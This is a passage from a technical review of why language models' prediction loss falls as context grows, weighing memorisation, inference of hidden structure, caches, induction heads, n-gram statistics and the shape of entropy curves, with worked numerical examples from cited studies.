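Ghosh and colleagues applied this measure to language models that they trained further on strings from artificial grammars. When they enlarged the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, more strings fell below a fixed loss threshold, which many researchers treat as a sign of memorisation. But memorisation decreased on the stricter measure, because the model could now learn enough from the other strings to predict each one well. The model had still memorised some strings from every grammar when its loss on unseen strings was lowest, and nearly all the strings from the least predictable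 grammar. The model saw these small sets many times, so the amount of memorisation is no guide to ordinary training, but the result shows that a model can memorise examples while it is still getting better at predicting new ones.

In ordinary training, too, models memorise text while they are still learning grammar. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed passages through the training of the Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, loss on passages that the finished model could recite diverged from loss on comparison passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost double the figure for the comparison passages. The model's score on a test of basic grammar was only then reaching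 its first plateau.

This does not contradict Morris and colleagues' results, because they varied the amount of data, while Eichin and colleagues followed the order of events within one training run. However, Eichin and colleagues chose their 128 passages knowing which ones the finished model could recite, so part of the early difference may reflect passages that were easier to predict in the first place. Their analysis also suggests why duplicates matter. Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about frequently repeated passages, so the model needed to see them again. This training had much less effect on the rare passages that the model retained.

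### Recognising a stored document is inference

The averaging formula for a hidden fact $z$ also applies when $z$ is the identity of a stored document. Suppose a predictor has stored a passage perfectly and, before reading anything, gives that passage a probability of one in a billion. Suppose also that its loss on the passage would be 3.0 nats per token if it had not stored it. Each matching token then multiplies the odds that the text is the stored passage by $e^3$, or about 20. The odds are slightly better than even after seven tokens and more than 500 to 1 after nine. From then on, the predictor can give nearly all its probability to the correct next token.

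This is the same calculation as identifying a coin from its flips. The inference and memorisation views are therefore both compatible with a model narrowing down a hidden variable. They differ on which variable it is and whether knowing it helps predict text the model has not seen. Knowing a text's genre, topic or author may help as much with new documents as with stored ones, but knowing which stored document it comes from does not help with new ones.

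An ideal predictor recognises the passage in this example well before the 50th token, so recognition would not add to the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The GPT-Neo results suggest that real models need much more context. Many openings may be less distinctive than the one in the example, and a model that has stored a passage imperfectly may need more of it before it can continue correctly.

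There is no sharp line between storing a document and learning a general kind of document. A model that has seen thousands of copies of a software licence can predict a new copy with a different company's name in it. Knowledge of an author's published novels could also help it predict a newly discovered letter by the same author. In both cases, the model uses what it remembers to predict a text it has not stored.

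### Removing copies and using new text

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from the training data, is one way to reduce recall. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same web collection with and without it. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, deduplication cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, perhaps because the procedure missed some near-copies. They also found that a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on an altered and deduplicated version of the Pile, reproduced less of the original Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. How much text a model can recite evidently depends heavily on its training data as well as its size. Both comparisons measured extraction, so they do not show how much of the gain from context survives deduplication.

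Text written after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, is a stronger control because the model cannot have stored it, apart from quotations and standard phrases. Tan and colleagues tested their 80 models on newly published text of this kind, and their fitted curve still falls by roughly a third of a nat per token between one and ten billion parameters. That is several times the 0.09 nats estimated above for recall by the GPT-Neo models, even though those models span a 48-fold range of sizes rather than a tenfold one. The comparison is approximate because the models and texts differ, but stored copies of the test documents cannot account for the improvement.

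Perplexity also falls with context on new text, since the scientific papers that Qwen3-8B predicted better as it read further were newly published. Dated news articles allow a similar check on a different kind of document. Tests on new text don't rule out a weaker form of the memorisation view, however. A larger model may have stored more names, facts and stock phrases, which help it predict even documents written after its training ended.

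### Images and sound

Remembering names and phrases does not help a model predict pixels. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress small patches of grayscale photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, converting each pixel or sound sample to a text character. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each input was 2,048 bytes long. The Chinchilla models had been trained on web pages, books and code. Delétang and colleagues thought it possible but unlikely that some of the web pages contained images or sound encoded as text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model.

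| Compressor | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| PNG, an image format | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |

The paper's abstract reports lower figures for the largest model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. By either set of figures, the model compresses better than the formats designed for each kind of data. The small model roughly doubled the size of images and speech, as it did with random bytes.

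Since the large models had almost certainly not stored these images and recordings, they must have adapted to them from the context. Delétang and colleagues found that compression generally improved as the models processed more of an input. The patterns the models used may have been simple. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a rule that favours recent values would already help. Some of the advantage of size may come from something even simpler, which is learning to stop predicting text. The largest Chinchilla model also did 8 percentage points better than the smallest on random bytes, where a model can learn nothing else. Barenholtz's random token sequences showed the same kind of adaptation. It could account for the entire gain from size on speech, which was only 3.9 points, but the 14.2-point gain on images is harder to explain this way.

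Later work has narrowed the original claim. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) points out that the image result is for grayscale pictures and that treating each colour channel as a separate grayscale picture has many limitations. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested Llama-2-7B, another text-trained model, on twelve audio datasets. Most had 16 or 24 bits per sample, as ordinary recordings do, compared with the 8 bits that Delétang and colleagues used. FLAC, a specialised audio compressor, did better on eleven. On LibriSpeech, the source of the original speech samples, Llama reduced the 16-bit recordings to 61% of their original size and FLAC to 57%. Llama still compressed all twelve datasets, by 7% to 44%. So text-trained models do not generally beat specialised audio compressors,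 but they can exploit regularities in a kind of data that they have not stored.

This ability seems to need a large model. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained models of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. The models beat standard compressors on the kinds of data in their training set but not on other kinds. Chinchilla and Llama have far more parameters, but they were also trained on different text, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of size.

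Like Elmoznino and colleagues, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues treat the weights as part of the complete message, although *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether to count them. The weights of the largest Chinchilla model take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them would make the compressed version of one gigabyte of images about 140 times the size of the original. That makes the model impractical for compressing one gigabyte of data, but it is not evidence that the model had memorised the images.

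## The view that repetition and word statistics explain the fall

Testing a model on newly published text rules out recall of that text, but new documents still repeat themselves. A news report about a trial uses the same names, legal terms and phrases throughout. A program that counted these words and raised their probability accordingly would predict the end of the report better than the beginning, without any representation of the trial or the journalist. On this view, most of the gain from context comes from counting and copying, and larger models do better mainly because they hold more detailed statistics about which words follow which.

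Words repeat within a document much more often than chance would suggest. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, gives the example of Noriega, the former ruler of Panama. If a document mentions him once with probability $p$ and mentions are independent, it should mention him twice with probability $p^2$. Church found that the probability was closer to $p/2$. For a name that appears in one document in 1,000, that means a second mention in one document in 2,000 rather than one in a million. A document that has mentioned a rare name once therefore has roughly an even chance of mentioning it again.

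### A cache of recent words

Researchers in speech recognition began to exploit this in the late 1980s with cache models, which keep a store of recent words and make them more likely. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words on its own Wikipedia page but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. The simplest cache model mixes the prediction of a fixed model with the word's frequency in the recent text:

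$$p(w) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{fixed}}(w) + \lambda\,\frac{c(w)}{n}$$

Here $c(w)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the last $n$ tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the cache.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the fixed model gives a certain name a probability of 0.00001, which is a loss of 11.5 nats. If the name fills 5 of the last 500 tokens, the mixture gives it $0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001009$, and the loss is 6.9 nats. If one token in 100 is such a name, this reduction of 4.6 nats lowers the average loss by about 0.046 nats.

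The cache also adds 0.105 nats to the loss on any token that is not in the last 500, because that token keeps only nine-tenths of its fixed probability. If 20 in every 100 tokens are missing from the cache, the average loss rises by 0.021 nats, which cancels almost half of the gain from the names. Common words such as "the" make little difference, because they are about as frequent in the cache as anywhere else.

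Grave and colleagues built a more selective version, the neural cache. It stores each word with the network's internal state just before that word, and raises the probability of words that followed states similar to the current one. *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (2018) illustrates the difference with an article on the Chinese poet Du Fu. After "Du", the neural cache gives "Fu" a much higher probability than a plain word count does, because the two words keep occurring together.

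Grave and colleagues added this cache to a recurrent network without any further training. On Wikipedia articles, a cache of 100 words lowered perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and a cache of 2,000 words lowered it to 68.9. These are gains of 0.20 and 0.37 nats, so a cache that can only favour words it has already seen helps more when it covers more context. But the network's states may carry information about the topic, so the neural cache isn't purely a counting device. When Grave and colleagues started from a network trained on about 50 times as much text, the 2,000-word cache gained only 0.18 nats on the same articles. The better network may already have been raising the probability of some repeated words without the cache.

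Repetition can also help on tests meant to require broad understanding of a passage. LAMBADA consists of passages from novels whose last word people can guess after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only the last sentence. The cache cut the network's perplexity on these last words from 4,088 to 138. More than 83% of the passages already contained the missing word. On a control set where only 14% of passages did, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129.

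### How an induction head copies

A plain cache ignores word order, so it makes "Dursley" more likely everywhere once the name has appeared. Copying is more precise, because it makes "Dursley" more likely after "Mrs" if it followed "Mrs" last time. Olsson and colleagues studied the circuit that does this copying inside transformers. It consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier positions in the text to a later one.

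Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. A head in an early layer, called the previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Dursley" holds the information that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares this token with the records at earlier positions and finds the match at "Dursley". It attends to that position and raises the score of the token there, so "Dursley" becomes a more likely next word.

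The circuit normally needs two layers, because the second head uses the first one's output. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is not a stored table of common phrases. Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads by giving models a sequence of random tokens twice. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repetition, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more likely. Random tokens have no topic or author, so this behaviour requires no knowledge of either.

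### What the evidence shows about induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats at first and then jumped to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. After the jump, the difference barely changed with further training, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. Ordinary one-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much from context.

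A gain of 0.4 nats is large for repetition alone. For the plain cache above to produce it, almost 9 in every 100 tokens would have to be names that each save 4.6 nats. Copying a repeated phrase in order can save more than the cache does, because each successive token can become nearly certain. Starting the measurement at the 50th token also favours the copying explanation, because the model has already made the easiest inferences by then.

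The changes on individual tokens fit this account. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, most of the tokens whose loss changed during the jump belonged to repeated text. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

Two events that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by experiment. They changed the transformer so that a head could match on a mixture of the current token and the one before it, which lets a single layer do what the induction circuit does. One-layer models with this change did show the large gain from context, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. They also removed individual heads from trained models and measured the loss again. In small attention-only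 models, almost all the gain from context came from induction heads.

The evidence is weaker for small models that also have MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Removing induction heads from these models still reduced the gain from context. But some of that gain may come from attention and MLP layers working together, and removing a head disrupts that too. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the result only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of the gain in these models.

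The experiments in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not remove heads from the full-scale models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The main evidence for those models is that induction heads and the gain in in-context learning appeared together, but only about 15 snapshots of each model were available to establish the timing. The paper also suggests a possible common cause, which is that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads along with other circuits that use context. Larger models have room for more of these circuits, so results from small models may not carry over. Even where the causal evidence is strong, removing a head shows what a finished model relied on, not what it would have learned if its training had discouraged copying.

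### Word sequences from the training text

Caches and induction heads use repetition within a document. An n-gram model uses another surface statistic, predicting each token from how often it followed the same $n-1$ tokens in the training text. Short n-grams can help explain why models improve with size or training, but they can't explain a gain from distant context because they use only the last few tokens.

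Repetition and word statistics account for much of what models predict. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules from the last seven tokens. Each rule keeps some tokens, drops others and treats others as wildcards, then looks up what followed that pattern in the training text. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the best of 378 rules had the same top choice as the model for 78% of tokens in new stories. A slightly different way of choosing the best rule raised this to 79%, and the corresponding figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68%.

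However, Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some of the agreement is bound to be luck. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest stretch of up to seven tokens that occurs in the training text, agreed with the model on 56.7% of tokens. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they do not show why one rule fits at one token and another at the next. Matching the model's top choice is also a looser standard than matching its probabilities, which determine the loss.

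Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on n-gram length. Their program finds the longest stretch of text leading up to the current position that also occurs in a collection of 360 billion tokens, and counts which tokens follow it there. They filtered out documents in the collection that overlapped heavily with the test text. The counts gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for ordinary 5-grams. The figure was above 75% when the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, though predicting from matches that long is close to recalling particular passages.

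Mixing these counts into Llama-2's predictions lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20, which is a 0.10-nat drop in loss. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss fell by 0.14 nats. The larger model may have gained less because it had already absorbed more of the statistics, but even it had not absorbed all of them. The counts also correctly predicted more than a fifth of the tokens to which Llama-2 gave very little probability. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined model may be worse at writing text, because the counts sometimes favour a completely irrelevant word.

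Other work suggests that transformers are not naturally good at counting n-grams. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but when the model's probabilities were arbitrary, trained transformers learned them less well than count-based methods did.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, spanning the transformer and two other designs. For each snapshot, they predicted the log-probability it gave to a word from three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and the similarity of its meaning to that of the words before it. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance.

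That peak comes early in training, when models mostly reproduce word frequencies. The fit then declines, most of all in the largest models, although the three quantities still explain at least half the variance at the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues think the largest models are probably using more complex cues by then. They also found that larger models moved further from single-word frequencies and closer to 5-gram probabilities, as the surface-statistics view would suggest. But the test used words in isolated sentences, so it has little bearing on what a model gains from hundreds of tokens of context. One of the three quantities, the average meaning of the preceding words, is also hard to classify as a surface statistic, because it gives a crude estimate of the topic, which is hidden structure.

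### Counting can be the right way to infer

Defenders of the inference view can accept most of this evidence and still deny that it counts against their view. If every bias of a coin is equally likely, the ideal predictor only needs to count heads and flips. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, it predicts heads on the next flip with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

The same holds for words. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a standard model in which each document has its own hidden set of word probabilities. The source draws this set once and then draws every word from it independently. Let $b(w)$ be the average probability of word $w$ across documents. A second number, $\alpha$, controls how much documents differ. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) explains that when $\alpha$ is small, word probabilities vary widely between documents and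 words occur in bursts, and that the differences vanish as $\alpha$ grows without limit. In the usual version of this model, where the hidden probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, the ideal prediction after $n$ words is

$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\alpha\,b(w)+c(w)}{\alpha+n} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,b(w)+\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\cdot\frac{c(w)}{n}$$

This is the cache formula, with $\lambda = n/(\alpha+n)$. With two possible words, $b = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 2$, it becomes the coin rule. With $\alpha = 4{,}500$ and $n = 500$, the weight on the cache is 0.1, and the name from the earlier example again has a probability of 0.001009. The cache, which seemed to represent nothing about the document, therefore computes the ideal prediction for a source with hidden word probabilities, except that it keeps its weight fixed. The ideal weight rises from about 0.01 after 50 words to just over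 0.5 after 5,000, because a longer text is better evidence about its own vocabulary.

The text could even come from a process with no hidden variable. An urn could hold 4,500 balls, each marked with a word, in proportion to the words' average frequencies (fractions of a ball are allowed). Someone repeatedly draws a ball, writes down its word, and returns the ball with a copy. *Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (2017) points out that this process is equivalent to the model with hidden word probabilities. Any given text has the same probability under both, so no measurement of loss on such texts could show whether a predictor was inferring the hidden probabilities or adding copies to an urn.

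The equivalence depends on a very simple model of text. The 2017 paper notes that this model treats all words as equally prone to repetition, whereas names recur in bursts and words like "of" are spread more evenly. The model also ignores word order. Still, the equivalence shows that finding a counting or copying mechanism inside a language model would not refute the claim that it infers hidden structure, because an ideal predictor uses that mechanism for some sources.

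### Where counting and inference give different answers

Only texts where simple counting gives the wrong prediction can test the two views against each other. One example is the bag with two coins, biased 0.9 and 0.1 towards heads. After three heads and two tails, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin favours heads, so the ideal probability of another head is 0.82. The raw frequency of heads is 0.6, and the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ gives 0.57. The tally still contains all the relevant information from the tosses, but to use it properly, a predictor must also use the fact that there are only two kinds of coin. A model that still predicted 0.6 after training on many such sequences would be counting heads without correctly inferring which coin was being tossed.

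Order can matter too. Suppose half of all sequences come from a source that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9, and half from a source that switches to the other symbol with probability 0.9. After heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails, the tally is even, but the probability that the next symbol is heads is almost 0.9. Counting pairs of adjacent symbols would work here but fail on a more complicated source. Someone who holds the surface-statistics view can always propose a richer statistic afterwards, so a fair test has to fix the counting rule in advance. In Nguyen's results, agreement fell by more than 20 percentage points when one fixed rule replaced the best of hundreds.

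In ordinary text, the clearest cases of prediction that repetition can't explain involve words that have not yet appeared. A model that identifies a text as a recipe can assign "simmer" a higher probability before the word is first used. A cache of the recipe's earlier words cannot do this, and neither can an induction head that copies literally. Errors are harder to interpret. The model that predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" was wrong about "Mrs Potter", but a careful reader who had seen "Mrs Dursley" twice might have expected the same. Errors count against inference only if the model makes them repeatedly in cases where the text already contained enough evidence for an ideal predictor to do better.

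One of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model does more than copy literally. They gave the model lines made of two words and a number, such as "March snake: 0" and "purple snake: 2". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit, so looking for an earlier line with the same animal could lead to the wrong number. On similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to lines of the correct type, compared with roughly a quarter if it had ignored the type. It often skipped lines that shared a word but were of the wrong type. The same head also passed the test for copying random tokens, so passing that test does not show that a head can only copy.

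## What the shape of the loss curve can and cannot show

Counting, copying and inference often lead to the same prediction for a single token, but they might differ in how quickly loss falls as the context grows. A cache of names should help after a few mentions, while a model that keeps learning about a document could improve for thousands of tokens. If each mechanism produced a distinct curve, researchers could tell from the curve alone which one made the loss fall.

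### A curve from human guesses

The first such curve came from human readers. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a game in which a reader guesses the next symbol of an unfamiliar passage until the guess is right. There are 27 possible symbols, the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 symbols, the reader's first guess was right 79 times.

To measure the effect of context, Shannon had a reader guess letters in 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With 14 preceding letters to go on, the reader's first guess was right 60 times out of 100. In a similar test with about 100 preceding letters, it was right 80 times out of 100. To convert these results into bits, Shannon imagined that the reader had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could reconstruct the passage if told only how many guesses each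 letter had taken. The guess counts therefore carry the same information as the text, and their frequencies give an upper limit on its entropy. A further argument gives a lower limit. With 14 letters of context the limits were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter, and with about 100 they were 0.6 and 1.3.

These limits are too loose to determine the shape of the curve. The upper limit rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits between five and six letters of context, which must be sampling error. There are also no measurements between 14 letters and about 100. Shannon thought that structure spanning paragraphs and chapters might make English even more predictable.

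In 1990, W. Hilberg argued that the same data fitted a curve that never levels off. In the title of his German paper, which *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) cites, he asked whether the well-known limit is a misinterpretation of Shannon's experiments. He proposed that the total entropy of the first $n$ letters grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the loss on the next letter falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ towards zero. A loss of 1 bit after 100 letters would then become 0.1 bits after 10,000.

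According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), researchers now consider this too strong, and the modern version of the hypothesis allows some randomness to remain however long the context. The total entropy is then

$$H(n) = hn + An^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where $h$ is the entropy rate, the loss that remains with unlimited context. The information that one stretch of $n$ letters gives about the next $n$ is $2H(n)-H(2n)$, which equals $A(2-2^{\beta})n^{\beta}$. The entropy rate cancels out. As *L²M* (2025) points out, a power law in this shared information therefore cannot settle whether the loss would eventually reach zero.

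### Language models as the guessers

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, extended the curve to about 10,000 characters by replacing the human reader with a language model. They used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on far less data. Their main test text was C4, a large collection of web pages. They averaged each curve over 30,000 passages of the same length, so the mix of short and long documents could not change along the curve.

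At 100 characters of context, the models' losses lay within Shannon's limits. The losses kept falling up to the longest contexts Scheibner and colleagues could measure, with no sign of a plateau, but much more slowly than the data from short contexts would have suggested. Three of the models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, despite clear differences below 100. The fourth, Scheibner and colleagues' own model, had a higher loss and improved a little more slowly at long context lengths.

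The models differed in more than size, so the agreement between those with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters does not show that size makes no difference. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B partly on the predictions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3 8B also learned from a larger model in its family. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of what the larger model has learned. The amount of training text also varied, from 4 trillion tokens for OLMo to 36 trillion for Qwen.

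The curve also depended on the kind of text. OLMo's loss was much higher on poetry than on web pages or Wikipedia, and it seemed to reach a genuine plateau on poetry. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether such differences came from the texts themselves or from how much similar text was in the models' training data.

As context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable. These tokens accounted for about half of the fall in OLMo's average uncertainty, and a general shift towards lower uncertainty accounted for the rest. A model could become nearly certain of a token by copying a repeated phrase, recalling a memorized page or inferring the rules of a fixed format.

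In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, but loss at long contexts kept falling. The formation of induction heads would not by itself explain this slow improvement, since Olsson and colleagues found that they formed early in training and within a short period. Either gradual memorisation or gradual learning of how to infer structure could explain it.

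Memorisation is a particular concern because the models may have trained on some of the test pages. Scheibner and colleagues describe their own model's training data as a filtered subset of C4. They also tested BBC news articles, which they note are dated, making it possible to use text published after a model's training. But they report the BBC results only in an appendix figure covering the whole collection, with no separate curve for articles published after each model's cutoff, so the results do not show how much of the fall would remain without memorisation.

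### Connections between distant characters

Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range connections without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred a given distance apart and calculated the mutual information, which is how much knowing one character reduces uncertainty about the other. Most of it disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remained at distances of thousands of characters. In web text, this remainder fell roughly as distance to the power −0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by about a quarter. On Wikipedia, it was smaller and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond 1,000 characters.

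This calculation uses only the text, so a model's memory cannot have produced the result. But the result does not show that distant characters affect each other directly. In the example of the bag with two coins, any two flips of the same coin share 0.222 nats of information, whether they are neighbours or a thousand flips apart, because both depend on which coin is in use. Web pages differ in their use of capitals, digits and punctuation, and these differences alone would make characters share information across a whole page.

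### Three explanations of a continuing fall

If the next character depended directly on at most the last $R$ characters, the ideal loss would stop falling once the context reached $R$ characters. On this account, the measured fall means that the next character depends directly on text up to nearly 10,000 characters back.

The second possibility that Scheibner and colleagues consider is a hidden variable shared by the whole text, such as a topic that determines how often each word occurs. In the simplest version, the words are independent once the topic is known. They estimate that if the curve has not levelled off, the randomness remaining in this version must be less than half a bit per character. At six characters per word, including the space, that is less than 3 bits per word, equivalent to a choice among fewer than eight equally likely words. No ordinary topic restricts vocabulary that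 much. A source that combines a topic with grammar, like the one Kong and colleagues analysed, could have much less randomness left.

Direct dependence and a shared variable are not always distinct, as the equivalence between the urn and a source with hidden word probabilities showed.

The remaining explanation is hierarchy. Phrases form sentences, sentences form paragraphs, and a paragraph's role in the whole text affects its words. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) had language models divide 925 stories into coherent parts, then keep dividing those parts until they reached single tokens or small groups of tokens. They compared the resulting trees with trees made by splitting a text at random into at most four parts at each level. The random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, and the loss of Llama-3.3-70B on the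 stories was 2.56.

This match is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it looks. Tree entropy measures how many ways a text can be divided, while the model's loss measures uncertainty about the text's words, and two different quantities can have similar values. The calculation also uses only the sizes of the parts, which random cuts reproduce well. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's divisions preserved far more grammatical clauses than random ones, so the trees reflect real structure. But the match concerns the overall level of loss, so it cannot show that hierarchy causes loss to fall as context grows.

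### What different sources predict

Some of these explanations do predict different curves. The table shows how an ideal predictor's loss approaches its limit after $n$ tokens.

| Kind of source | Approach to the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite order: only the last $R$ tokens matter | Plateau after $R$ tokens | A source that never emits two 1s in a row |
| Simple hidden Markov model | Exponential decay | A hidden state that occasionally switches |
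| A few distinct processes, one chosen for each text | Roughly exponential decay | The bag with two coins |
| A fixed number of unknown continuous quantities | Proportional to $1/n$ | Coins of every bias |
| Nested grammar with similar structure at every scale | Power law $n^{-\eta}$ | Phrases within sentences within sections |

Whether dependence between tokens decays exponentially or as a power law depends on how the number of steps connecting them grows with distance. Suppose a hidden state has two values and switches with probability 0.1 at each step. The correlation between its values $n$ steps apart is $0.8^n$. After 50 steps almost no correlation is left, so older tokens barely help prediction. In a nested grammar, the path between distant tokens can be much shorter. If every unit divides into two, a path of about 20 steps up and down the tree connects tokens 1,000 places apart, and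 doubling the distance adds only two steps. If each step preserves 80% of the dependence, each doubling of distance preserves 64% of it, which is a power law.

Every row of the table except finite order has hidden structure, which produces three different kinds of curve. The shape therefore indicates how much there is to learn from the context and how soon a predictor can learn it, but not whether the predictor represents what it has learned as a topic, a grammar or a set of counts.

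### How well a power law fits

In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested the power law on 500 historical books and 500 long scientific documents. They scored the same 32-token spans at every context length, whereas Scheibner and colleagues had scored different tokens at each length. The loss fell over twelve doublings of the context, with no plateau. The curves were similar for spans a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a document. Larger models had lower losses, but their curves had much the same shape.

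Each doubling of the context reduced the loss by about four-fifths as much as the previous doubling. This corresponds to an exponent $\eta$ between 0.27 and 0.38, well below the value of 1 for a source with a fixed number of unknown quantities. Lufkin and colleagues also estimated the exponent from the information shared by adjacent stretches of text, and this estimate was 0.05 to 0.07 higher in all eight combinations of model and collection. They consider this reasonable agreement, though the consistent direction of the difference suggests that the power law is only approximate or that one of the methods has a bias.

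The loss curve does not follow a power law for every kind of text. In computer code, the gain from each doubling of context stayed roughly constant up to about 1,000 bytes, then declined. In mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean, the gain peaked at a few hundred bytes.

For the books and scientific documents, the result is evidence against a finite-order source with a short range and against any source with only a few unknown quantities. It cannot rule them out at all scales, because a sum of exponentials can look like a power law over a limited range. A hidden Markov model with components that forget after about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens could produce a similar curve. Models may also have memorized some of the historical books, and recall need not follow any of the forms in the table.

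### Attributing the fall to an unknown grammar

De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, attributes the slow fall in loss to uncertainty about each document's grammar. He starts from a random grammar whose rules replace a hidden symbol with two others or with a word. Each document has its own version of this grammar, with some rules switched on and others off. A reader doesn't know in advance whether a rule is on, but finds out the first time the document uses it. Each new rule therefore provides one bit, or $\ln 2$ nats, of information about the grammar.

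If $p(K)$ is the number of different rules in the first $K$ tokens, the extra loss from not knowing the grammar is

$$\ln 2\,\,[\,p(K+1)-p(K)\,]$$

A text uses many new rules at first and fewer later. In this model $p(K)$ grows roughly as $K^a$, with $a$ below 1, so the extra loss falls roughly as $K^{a-1}$.

De Giuli fitted this formula to the curves that Scheibner and colleagues had published, and they agreed closely over most of the range. The fits imply grammars with about 70 hidden symbols for web text. But when he assumed that each rule provides only a twentieth as much information, the fits were equally good and implied about 10,000 symbols. The curve therefore does not determine the size of the grammar or how much information each rule provides. A good fit also does not test whether the fall at long contexts comes almost entirely from learning the grammar, because that is the model's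 main assumption.

The fits are also worse at long contexts, where it matters most whether the curve levels off. For Llama and Qwen, the measured loss kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the fitted curve was already flattening. He estimates that the loss with unlimited context would be about 0.7 to 0.84 bits per character for web text and Wikipedia. Scheibner and colleagues had argued from the same curves that a shared hidden variable would have to leave less than half a bit. The two conclusions differ because they depend on what the curve does beyond the measured range.

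The measured range constrains the limit only weakly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the loss is 0.80 bits per character after 1,000 characters and 0.72 after 10,000. One curve through these points approaches a limit of 0.70 bits as $n^{-0.7}$, and another approaches 0.64 bits as $n^{-0.3}$. At about 3,160 characters, midway between the points on a logarithmic scale, the curves differ by less than 0.01 bits. De Giuli estimated the noise in the real curves at about 0.02 bits in either direction. A third curve, which drops by 0.08 bits with every tenfold increase in context, also stays within the noise between the two points, yet it has no limit above zero. Losses at short contexts would distinguish the three curves, but results at those lengths differ between models, and spelling and sentence grammar strongly affect them.

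### Attributing the fall to richer internal states

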